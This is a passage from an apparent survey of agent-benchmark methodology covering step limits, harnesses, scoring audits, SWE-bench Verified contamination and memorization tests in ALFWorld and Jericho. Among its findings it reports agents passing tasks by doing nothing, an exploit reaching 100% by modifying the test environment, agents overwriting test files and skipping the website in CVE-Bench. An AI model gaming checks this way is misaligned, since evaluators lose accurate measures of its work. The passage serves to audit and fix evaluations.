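An average ALFWorld solution takes about six commands, which makes even a limit of 20 look generous. But an agent that doesn't know where things are needs many more. In the tests by Choudhury and Sodhi, GPT-4o completed 65.7% of the games and used 20.2 commands per game on average. If every failed game ran to the limit of 30, its successful games must have averaged about 15 commands:

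(20.2 − 0.343 × 30) / 0.657 ≈ 15

The same calculation gives about 10 commands for the trained model, which completed 91.8%. Under *LifeMem*'s limit of 20, GPT-4o would probably lose more of its successes than the trained model would. The step limit can therefore change the gap between two agents' scores as well as the scores themselves.

The effect is much larger in Jericho, where even a player who follows a published solution can't finish many of the games in 100 commands. Cui and colleagues ran each game five times for 500 commands, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored far higher by the end than they had after 100 commands.

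| Player | Jericho score at 100 steps | Jericho score at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 |
| Walkthrough | 58.2 | 95.8 |

GPT-6 Astra misses about three quarters of the available score at 100 steps, but the walkthrough, a stored solution for each game, also misses much of it, reaching only 58.2 by then. The walkthrough's score isn't a strict ceiling, because a faster route may exist. GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 43% of the walkthrough's at 100 steps to 70% at 500, while the gap in points narrows only from 33 to 29. Cui and colleagues report raw scores to keep results at different step limits on the same scale, and give the walkthrough's score as a reference.

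More steps would not close the whole gap. In 29 of the 54 games, none of GPT-6 Astra's five runs reached the maximum score, although the walkthrough reaches it within 500 commands in 21 of those games. In *Sorcerer*, for example, the walkthrough earns every point within 300 commands, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 10% after 500 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 11%.

Older models gained far less from extra steps. OpenAI's o3 scored 13.3% on *Zork1* with 100 commands and only 20.9% with 1,000, still below the 29.1% that the walkthrough reaches in 100. Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in that game within 500 commands in all five runs, partly because newer models can follow a remembered solution. A limit of 100 commands lowers o3's score only slightly, but it leaves most of what the newest models can do unmeasured. A step limit that was reasonable when a benchmark came out may need to change as models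 improve.

Testers don't have to rerun everything to check whether more steps would raise an agent's score. In the 300-step test by Cui and colleagues, the models that gained most in Jericho had still been reaching new situations late in their first 100 steps of the easier games (rank correlation 0.93). If an agent's last 30 commands before the cutoff only repeat earlier ones, more steps will probably add little. The TALES software can also replay a finished run and let the model continue from its last command, so a longer test doesn't have to start from the beginning.

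An average across games can hide how sharply the step limit affects particular ones. In four Jericho games, the walkthrough earns no points in its first 50 commands and all of them by its 100th, so an agent following it perfectly would score 0 with a 50-step limit and 100 with a 100-step limit.

### Minimal and full harnesses

With a minimal harness like the one in TALES, differences in score come mainly from the models. Cui and colleagues don't object to more elaborate harnesses, but they want researchers to document what the harnesses add.

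The case for a full harness is that people rarely use agents with a minimal one. A working agent may have a memory, a planner, tools and several chances to recover from an error, and a company choosing between products wants to know how the whole system performs. Park and Kwon argue that agents tend to drift from their goal as their history grows, and that a separate planning component reduces this drift. If they are right, a test with a minimal harness treats the drift as a weakness of the model, even though a developer could fix it with ordinary engineering.

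Every harness, even a minimal one, suits some models better than others. TALES shows the model the whole history of the game, which favors models that handle long texts well, and several Claude models needed an action tool before their scores were meaningful. The bias is easier to see when the harness is short and public.

The two approaches are compatible if researchers report both scores. Cui and colleagues propose measuring the contribution of a full harness as the difference between its score and that of the minimal one. If a system with memory and summaries solved the Jericho games, that difference would show how much the additions had contributed. The difference can vary by model, so researchers have to measure it separately for each one. On the household and science tasks, LifeMem added 35 points for GPT-4o mini and 16 for DeepSeek. Both runs also need the same games, step limit and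 number of attempts, or the difference will include the effects of changing those conditions.

### What to disclose

A reader should be able to reconstruct the test from the paper. The right-hand column below gives the necessary record for the main ALFWorld test in TALES, as an example of how short it can be.

| Setting | Entry for TALES |
|---|---|
| Games | 12, from the seen and unseen sets, chosen by the default seed |
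| Prompt | three sentences, with no solved examples |
| Admissible commands | not shown |
| Templates and rules | not shown; `help` costs one step |
| History and memory | all earlier commands and replies; no other memory |
| Handling of replies | sent to the game unaltered; an action tool for some Claude models |
| Step limit | 100; the prompt doesn't mention it |
| Attempts | one per run, averaged over five runs |
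| Candidates per command | one |
| Model settings | temperature 0 where possible; stated reasoning effort or token cap |
| Training on the games | none by the testers |

The record should also include the environment version, since ALFWorld's placement command has changed. It should also list the model's reasoning effort, because the score can vary with it. On these 12 games, o3 averaged 70.0% at low effort, 88.3% at medium and 81.7% at high.

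If two papers differ in any of these settings, the safest way to compare their agents is to run one of them under the other paper's conditions. When that isn't possible, it still helps to know which agent the conditions favored. If one agent scored higher than another on the same games with fewer steps and no command list, its advantage is unlikely to come from the conditions. If the agent with more steps and more help scored higher, the scores alone can't show which agent is better.

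## Checking that the scoring is right

The checks so far assume that each task was scored correctly. But a scoring program can pass an agent that didn't do the task or fail one that did. An undeserved fail may come from an error in the program, a wrong stored answer, or a request that nobody could carry out.

Wrong failures matter more as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 10 of them reject every correct solution.

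| Share of the 90 sound tasks solved | Failures on sound tasks | Failures on faulty tasks | Faulty tasks as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 80% | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |

Someone studying the weakest model's failures would learn mostly about the model. Someone studying the strongest model's failures would learn mostly about the benchmark.

Wrong passes, by contrast, raise weaker models' scores more. If the 10 faulty tasks accepted anything, a model that solves half its tasks would gain five points it hadn't earned, while one that solves 95% would gain half a point. An agent that looks for loopholes is an exception, because it can gain much more. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that one exploit scored 100% on three coding and command-line benchmarks without solving a single task, because the tests ran in an environment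 the agent could modify.

Most of the failures a benchmark records can come from errors in the benchmark itself. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 250 questions from four physics benchmarks, choosing only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The reviewers blamed the question or its stored answer in 143 cases, the grading program in 95, and the model in 12. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the stored answer, √6P/18. Once reviewers found a question faulty, they didn't go on to judge the model's response, so the 143 cases can't all be counted as correct answers.

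### An audit of ten agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in the scoring and seven in the tasks. All ten had gaps in how results were reported, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. A benchmark can fail the checklist on a small point, so the researchers also ran experiments to measure how much some of the faults changed the scores.

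| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | help customers with bookings | an agent passes some tasks by doing nothing | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| WebArena | run errands on websites | the scorer ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model acting as judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | write code for graphics chips | tests vary the numbers but not the size or memory layout of the data | about 31 points too high |
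| SWE-Lancer | do freelance programming jobs | the agent can overwrite the test files | up to 100% with no job done |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | operate a computer | websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

When a customer in τ-bench asks for something the rules forbid, the scorer checks that the booking database hasn't changed. This is a sensible check, but an agent that returns an empty reply passes it just as one that refuses politely does.

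An agent that gives only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, so 38% is the right baseline for judging an airline score, rather than zero. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, so it must have failed some tasks that an empty reply would pass. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this problem. A few tasks in both sets ask for information and search the agent's reply for the right string, so an agent that recites the entire database passes them.

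### Cheap tests of a scoring program

A do-nothing agent takes almost no compute to run and should fail every task. If it passes one, the scorer is accepting the starting state. A random agent, which picks valid commands without reading the goal, should score close to zero. On the ScienceWorld task mentioned earlier, one scored 0.63.

Each task's stored solution should pass, so the tester runs it in the real environment and looks for failures. The tester then has to find the cause of a failure before attributing it to the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues ran the stored solutions for 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, 22 solutions failed their tests, 10 produced no verdict, and one environment wouldn't build. They attributed all 33 problems to their own setup and excluded those tasks.

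Small changes to a known solution test the scoring more precisely. The solution should fail if a necessary step is removed, but still pass if a harmless one is added, such as looking up a record again. Zhang and colleagues did this for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

| What the scorer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed the known solution and its equivalents, failed everything else | 89 |
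| Failed the do-nothing agent but passed at least one near miss | 33 |
| Could not detect inaction from the database | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the scorer caught 53% of the near misses on average, so an agent that skipped a required step or got one detail slightly wrong would pass about half the time. The 24 tasks in the last row all come from the airline domain, and the do-nothing agent got full marks on 23 of them. Zhu and colleagues had described this fault more than a year earlier.

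If the scorer checks only that the database is unchanged after a forbidden request, an agent that does nothing will pass. The scorer could also require a message that explains the refusal. Alternatively, the benchmark could pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow and give credit only for handling both correctly, so that an agent that does nothing would fail every pair.

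The last test is to read the transcripts of odd results. *τ-bench* (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each retail task and inspected the stored answers for any task with no successes. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for easy tasks that agents always fail, because the tasks may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on the hard tasks, because those agents may have found a shortcut.

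Passes are worth checking just as carefully. While repairing CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack, making a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server directly, without going through the website. Blocking this direct access lowered success rates by 10%.

### Scoring by the final state in text worlds

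The audit's ten benchmarks did not include ALFWorld, so anyone who relies on it should run these tests themselves. They are easy to run in a text game because a solution is a list of commands. The table below uses the bathroom episode described earlier, where the goal was to put a clean cloth in the bathtub basin.

| Commands sent to the game | Should it win? | Likely cause of the opposite result |
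|---|---|---|
| None | No | The goal was already true at the start |
| The nine commands of the known solution | Yes | The game is broken or its commands have changed |
| The same commands without `clean` | No | The scorer doesn't check that the cloth is clean |
| The same commands with the other cloth | Yes | The scorer accepts only one particular cloth |
| The same commands after opening an extra drawer | Yes | The scorer demands one exact route |

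The known solution ends with a `put` command. Newer releases use `move` instead, so replaying the solution on them would probably fail, and the tester would discover the change in seconds.

Checking the final state is more reliable than reading what the agent wrote, because an agent can report that it has canceled a booking without doing so, and only the database shows whether it did. Zhang and colleagues therefore score by the state wherever it conflicts with the transcript. Checking the final state also leaves the agent free to choose its own route. For this reason, *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, defines success as the expected change in the state.

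*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench because a comparison of databases gives "unambiguous success criteria". Two people who run the check on the same database will indeed always agree, but they will agree on a wrong answer if the target state was written down incorrectly. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on the university's agent leaderboard, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in the grading or the instructions.

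Scoring only the final state also ignores most of what the agent did to reach it. ALFWorld gives no credit for partial progress, and an agent that finds the cloth in nine commands scores the same as one that searches every drawer and finishes in 49. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents reviewing their own failed runs sometimes recorded bad habits as good practice, such as an exhaustive search that used up the step limit. In a game with a generous limit, the same search would count as a full success.

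Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, compared τ-bench runs by three models with successful reference runs. Each extra or missing database change lowered the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, while each extra or missing lookup lowered them by 1% to 19%. The researchers conclude that agents need closer supervision when they are about to change something. That is reasonable advice, but the scoring rule guarantees part of the result, since a lookup can't alter the database that the scorer compares.

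Scoring can also miss damage. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and then makes an identical one, the database may end up correct, though a real customer could have lost the seat. The database also doesn't show whether the agent asked for confirmation before issuing a refund. In ALFWorld, an agent can win after leaving the fridge and every drawer open, because the goal covers only the object and its destination. Zhu and colleagues recommend that scorers also check facts that should have stayed the same.

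A tester can recover much of this without changing the official score. They can count unnecessary changes by replaying each transcript and comparing the game's list of facts before and after. They can also count the commands in each successful run to see how efficient the agent was, and the subgoals reached in each failed run to see how close it came.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented scoring failure is in software engineering. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. To succeed, its changes must pass every test in a set it never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken.

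Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers quoted their scores on it in most major releases. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

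Its researchers picked 138 problems the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem a reviewer flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
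| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One problem asks the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a helper function from the original programmer's solution by its name, `get_annotation`. The description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one crashes before the tests begin. In another problem, the original fix corrected three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests check for all three even though the description covers only one.

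Quick checks would not have found these faults. Zhang and colleagues ran the original fixes for 140 of the 500 problems, and all of them passed. A fix that contains `get_annotation` will pass a test that requires it, and will still pass if someone adds a harmless line. To find a test that is too narrow, someone has to write a correct solution independently, or compare the test with the description and look for requirements the description doesn't state.

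OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns, trying different approaches to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix from a short excerpt of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, recited details of both the description and the fix. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, another model checked for leaks and people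 read the strongest cases.

This is good evidence that all three models' training data included some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much of the rise to 80.9% came from memorization. OpenAI wrote that models that had been trained on a problem were more likely to solve it, which makes sense when a test depends on a name that no one could guess. It didn't estimate the effect on the total score. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and advised other developers to do the same.

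### How much the flawed problems limit the score

The audit makes a simple calculation possible. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set:

82 / 500 = 16.4%

If the tests for 82 of the 500 tasks rejected every correct solution and the other 418 tasks were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, would then be less than 3 points below the maximum, and slow progress would be expected.

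This limit is only a rough estimate, and the true one may be higher. A flawed test rejects many correct solutions but not always all of them, and a model can pass by guessing or remembering the expected name. If the 31 near-impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82, then models can pass at least 449 of the 500 problems, and the limit is at least 89.8%.

This audit didn't examine the remaining 362 problems. They can't be impossible, because o3 solved them consistently, but their tests might still reject good solutions that differ from o3's or accept bad ones. An audit that starts from a model's failures can't find tests that are too easy to pass, and earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues had found 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified whose tests accepted incorrect fixes. Such tests inflate the scores of weaker models without raising the highest possible score.

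### The recommended successor

OpenAI suggested that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more varied problems. Its own memory test had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Objections came within a day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random problems, done with help from Claude. Its main complaint was that the tests often barely checked the requested feature. In one problem, people were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. Another problem used tests copied from a buggy version of the software, so a correct solution would fail.

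OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited the 731 public problems of a coding benchmark on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

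The most common fault differs between the two audits. OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems, just over a quarter of those they judged broken, and the AI agents named them in only 4.1%. The filter may explain part of the difference. If it missed problems with weak tests, neither group of reviewers would have seen them. The LessWrong audit used a random sample of problems instead.

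Subtracting the share of broken problems from 100% to find the maximum possible score is safe only after checking that those problems reject correct work. On SWE-bench Pro, if 30% of the problems were broken and rejected every solution, no model could score above 70%, yet the best had already reached 80.3%. That model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems, either because the tests were lenient or because it guessed what they required or remembered the solutions.

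### The corrections to τ²-bench

A benchmark with faulty scoring can sometimes still be used. Cuadron and colleagues manually checked every airline and retail task in τ-bench and estimated that its faults limited agents' scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. In one retail task, the stored answer required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid. In one airline task, it required sending a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the rules allow this only after a change or cancellation and the customer wanted neither. Many requests were also ambiguous. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card", and the scorer would accept only one of them.

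The same faults had carried over into τ²-bench, which reused both domains. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks in the original benchmark and tested three models before and after.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

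The three models scored within 6 points of each other on the original airline tasks, with GPT-5 last. After the tasks were corrected, GPT-5 came first and the scores spanned 20 points. Some of the gains may have come from easier tasks, since the corrections added detail to the requests as well as fixing the answers. Even so, the original scores did not show the large difference between GPT-5 and Qwen3.

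In March 2026, the benchmark's maintainers built on this work in a new release, *τ³-bench*, with more than 75 task fixes. They removed wrong expected actions, clarified instructions, and repaired requests that no agent could have satisfied. They also added the banking domain. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents, replayed 2,572 failed banking runs against the stored solutions and found that some tasks were impossible for a correct agent, because the stored solution contradicted the instructions or depended on a choice they left open. The paper fixed those tasks and graded every method on the fixed version, including the baselines.

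*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task with a wrong expected answer. A customer asks the agent to cancel two flight reservations and to say what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. The agent also makes every expected change to the database, but the scorer fails it because its reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel.

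Zhang and colleagues ran their tests eight months after the March release. Their copy probably contained the corrections, since it included the new banking domain, but the do-nothing agent still passed 23 airline tasks. The corrections had dealt mainly with tasks that good agents were wrongly failing, and the do-nothing test detects a different error, in which bad agents pass.

Removing faulty tasks is quicker than repairing them. Princeton's leaderboard offers a clean version of the airline domain that drops the 24 tasks with known faults. The remaining 26 tasks give fairer but less precise results. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard error rises from about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks to about 10 with 26.

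A score needs to be reported with the benchmark's version number. When Terminal-Bench's (2026) maintainers repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, the largest gain among the agents they tested was 12.1%, with no change to the agent. A reader who compared an old score with a new one could easily mistake that gain for an improvement in the agent.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

In these cases, people found the faults by studying the benchmark. When models are very strong, the disagreements can also reveal faults. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numbers that an agent is very unlikely to guess, so grading looks simple.

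GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and software tools, at first seemed to have made several mistakes. The researchers took these back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, and in each case the physicist's own solution contained a subtle error. With the errors corrected, Astra's answers were right, and it scored 49 out of 50. A later check found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the grading now accepts each convention the agents used.

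The one remaining failure is hard to interpret. The problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it, and none of the five agents tested found the intended one. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". They kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to work from slightly imprecise data, but failing it may reflect the wording more than an agent's ability in physics.

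Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can bias the result in the model's favor, because it corrects errors in the answer key that hurt the model and leaves any that helped it. The risk is small in TheoPhysEval, where a model would have to arrive at the same wrong number as the expert, but much greater in benchmarks with yes-or-no answers or lenient tests. A fair review also rechecks a random sample of the answers marked correct, and the expert reworks each doubtful problem before seeing the model's answer.

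## Separating skill from memory and from training on the benchmark

Even when the scoring is correct, a success can be weak evidence for a paper's claim. Suppose a model's success rate on a set of puzzles rises from 40% to 80%. The same increase could have come from reading the solutions during training, practicing on hundreds of similar puzzles, or becoming better at solving problems in general.

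How well a score supports the paper's claim depends on what raised the score. If the model remembers the solutions, the score shows that it can recall them and carry them out, but not that it could find them. If it was trained on similar puzzles, the score supports a prediction about more puzzles of that kind, and may be good evidence that the training method works. Only general improvement supports a claim such as "this model plans better than that one". These causes often occur together, so a tester usually has to estimate how much each contributed.

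### Remembered walkthroughs in Jericho

Players have published walkthroughs for Jericho's games. On the first step of *Zork1*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues accept that part of a leading model's Jericho score now comes from following a remembered plan.

Their appendix on contamination also includes one passage of reasoning from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The character's sword was glowing, and the model guessed that the danger might be a grue, a monster from the *Zork* games, although the word had not yet appeared in this game. The passage shows that the model knew something about *Zork*, but not that it knew the solution. In a separate test with 1,000 commands, the same model earned only 15.3% of the points in *Zork1*.

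Cui and colleagues think newer models stand out more for recovering from setbacks than for what they remember. In their account, an older model starts a remembered sequence, then gets lost when its character dies or something else unexpected happens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, reached a score of 40 in *Zork1* by step 71, then spent its last 30 commands revisiting familiar places and retrying things that hadn't worked. GPT-6 Astra returns to the sequence and finishes it. It had to recover by playing on, because the researchers blocked the save, restore and undo commands in its 500-command runs.

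This reading is plausible, but the published failure counts give it little support. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 repeated errors and references to missing objects in the first 100 steps of each Jericho game. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 8.2, and the ten models at the top of the main ranking averaged between 7.7 and 11.6. These counts don't measure recovery directly, and a newer model might remember more of the walkthrough. A better test would put the walkthrough in every model's prompt, because if older models still got lost, memory could not explain the difference.

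A Jericho score therefore mixes recall of particular games, the ability to carry out a long plan, and puzzle solving. The mixture probably varies by game. After 500 commands, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on 18 of the 54 games and less than 25% on nine others, although all of them have walkthroughs. It scored 100% on *Zork3*, 86% on *Zork1* and 57% on *Zork2*.

High scores are still good evidence that a model can follow a long plan while the situation changes. They are weaker evidence for the deduction and commonsense reasoning in the original claim, because that claim holds only if the player has to work out the solution. Cui and colleagues release the agents' commands even for commercial games, so other researchers could count how many commands match those in a walkthrough, in the same order, and report separate average scores for games with many matches and games with few.

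### Training on ALFWorld's six task types

In ALFWorld, practice on the benchmark's training games is more of a concern than memory of solutions. Many papers report training a model by reinforcement learning on the 3,553 training games and testing it on the 134 unseen games.

The setup in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) is typical. Each training step uses 16 games, and the model plays each one eight times with a limit of 50 commands. A win earns 10 points and a loss earns none, with a deduction of 0.1 for invalid commands. The training method, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others at the same game:

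advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts win, and none contains an invalid command, each win gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Training makes the choices in the winning attempts more likely and those in the losing attempts less likely. The model practices all six task types this way, and it learns the exact command syntax from the deduction for invalid commands.

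Training on the benchmark can raise the score greatly. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, completed 18.7% of the unseen ALFWorld games before such training and 91.8% after it. The developers of the training method had reported 90.8% in 2025. Also in 2025, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* reported ALFWorld scores of 79.8% and 81.1% for the same model with two other training methods.

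By comparison, o3's best ALFWorld score in TALES was 88.3%, without such training or a list of valid commands. These scores don't show that Qwen2.5-7B plans better than o3. Researchers can still use scores after training to compare training methods fairly, provided the model and harness are the same.

### What "unseen" means

ALFWorld uses 120 simulated rooms, and its unseen games take place in rooms left out of training. The goals in these games may still pair a familiar object with a familiar destination, and the games always use the same six task types and commands as the training games.

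Shridhar and colleagues described this as a test of generalization outside the training distribution. That made sense for an agent working from images, because a new room looks different. In text, a new room is mostly a different list of numbered drawers and cabinets. Even in 2020, a small network they trained only on cooling tasks completed every unseen cooling game.

Some later papers describe the unseen games too broadly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) refers to variations with a "novel mechanism or object", although the games introduce no new mechanisms. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* calls the unseen games the "out-of-domain split". *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) more accurately notes that the test games stay close to the training games because both come from the same task types. The problem extends beyond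 ALFWorld. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that researchers test most reinforcement-learning methods for agents on tasks and interfaces similar to those used in training.

Chen and Chen showed how little the unseen games require by writing Patrol, a script that contains no language model. Patrol counts how often each kind of object appears in each kind of furniture in the training games, then searches a new room's furniture from most to least frequent for the target object. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there. Once it finds the target, it follows a fixed sequence of actions for that type of task.

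When the goal was to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol checked cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found the bowl in cabinet 4, and finished in ten commands. It completed all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 commands on average. ALFWorld's own rule-based expert completes 90.3%.

Patrol shows that a routine is enough to win, but a trained model might still be doing something more sophisticated. Chen and Chen investigated this by changing what the model could read. At each step, their harness gives the model the game's reply and a list of admissible commands. The list includes `take bowl 1 from cabinet 4` only if the bowl is there, so the model can use the list instead of the reply. They emptied the replies, added false `take` commands to the list, or did both. In another test, 30% of the model's attempts to handle an object failed without changing anything.

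| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 18.7% | 91.8% |
| Empty replies | 9.7% | 74.6% |
| False commands in the list | 19.4% | 83.6% |
| Both changes | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Some actions fail | 10.4% | 87.3% |

The trained model could win most games with either source of information, but it needed at least one. It wasn't just replaying fixed sequences, but it rarely reacted when a command failed, and repeated the failed command in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually detected the failure later, when a command that depended on the failed one wasn't available.

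These changes never occurred in training, so some of the lost points may reflect unfamiliarity rather than an inability to use the information. Chen and Chen suggest training another agent on the altered games as a control. If that agent did well, the original one had only lacked experience with the changes.

### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

A stricter test leaves whole task types out of training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained a model on four of ALFWorld's six task types and tested it on the other two. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model completed 58.1% of the cooling tasks and 36.0% of the tasks that require placing two objects. With a training method designed to encourage exploration, its scores were about 23 and 14 points higher, respectively.

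The 58.1% score would be surprisingly low for a model that had learned a general routine, because cooling follows the same plan as heating. But the two-object tasks may be harder for any model. To measure how much the missing practice lowered the score, a tester would also need scores for the same model trained on all six task types and for the model before training.

Zhao and colleagues studied agents that keep the model fixed and improve by writing lessons from their failures and reading them in later games. They tested one system that stores notes, another that edits a document of skills, and a third that revises guidance in the harness. For each model, they aimed to collect 200 ALFWorld games that it had failed three times in a row. After each update, the agent retried the games it had just learned from. At intervals, it also played the 134 unseen games without further learning.

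The lessons repaired some of the original failures, but scores on the unseen games rose little and sometimes fell. Lengthening the sequence to 800 games didn't help. The pattern was similar on other benchmarks. On a forum website, one model repaired 11.1% of its failed tasks while its success on new tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%, although that is only two tasks out of 27.

Wrong lessons were only part of the problem. The researchers manually checked the lessons in five combinations of model, system and benchmark, and kept only the correct ones. The agents then repaired slightly more of their old failures, but in four of the five cases they did no better on new tasks than an agent with no lessons. The correct lessons were often too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

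Agents that learned from their successes improved more on new tasks. But Zhao and colleagues took those successes from games the model had already won three times, so the lessons came from easier games as well as being more positive. The experiments also cover only written lessons, and training that changes the model itself may help more on new tasks.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Each test below removes one possible reason for a high score. Almost any change to a task can also make it harder, so the right-hand column gives a control for each test.

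| Test | What it removes | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written games | remembered solutions | people unfamiliar with both sets play the old and new games |
| Regenerated layouts | remembered object locations | a script that searches the same rooms in random order |
| Renamed commands | memorized command names | the same model before it trained on the benchmark |
| Renamed objects | memorized links between names and places | a parser that accepts the new names |
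| New task types | practice on those types | the same model trained on all types |
| Equal training for every model | differences in practice | more than one training method |

**New games.** No model can remember the solution to a game that didn't exist when it was trained, though it may have practiced a lot on similar games. Cui and colleagues tried a partial version of this test with *Break-In*, a less documented game outside TALES, with its built-in hints turned off. At step 177, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning connected a red hat with the comb of a cockerel that guarded a chicken coop. The model put on the hat 40 commands later, and the cockerel let it in.

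This looks like real puzzle solving, but it is one puzzle in one run, and "less documented" doesn't rule out a solution in the training data. Cui and colleagues propose generating entirely new games, where one model writes the game, a person checks it and another model plays it. Even these games would be useful as a test only until someone published the transcripts, unless the testers kept the games private.

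The nearest existing test of new layouts is ALFWorld's "seen" set, which repeats goals and rooms from training but moves the objects. An agent that had memorized a mug's exact location would fail. Patrol still completed 138 of the 140 games, because the objects stay in typical places.

A harder version could put the mug in a bathtub, where a frequency table of usual locations wouldn't help find it. This would also slow down a capable agent that reasonably starts with the kitchen cabinets, so the step limit should be long enough to search the whole room. An agent that can search will then still find the mug after checking the usual places, but one that knows only those places will keep going back to them.

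**Renamed commands.** Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best example with a control in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. They fine-tuned four open models on recorded runs from a collection that includes ALFWorld. They then replaced the command names with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept the full description of each command in the prompt and left the objects, tasks and effects of the commands unchanged. The last two columns below average the results for synonyms and symbols.

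| Model | Original names, before training | Original names, after | New names, before | New names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.5% | 30.5% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.5% | 46.0% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 37.0% |
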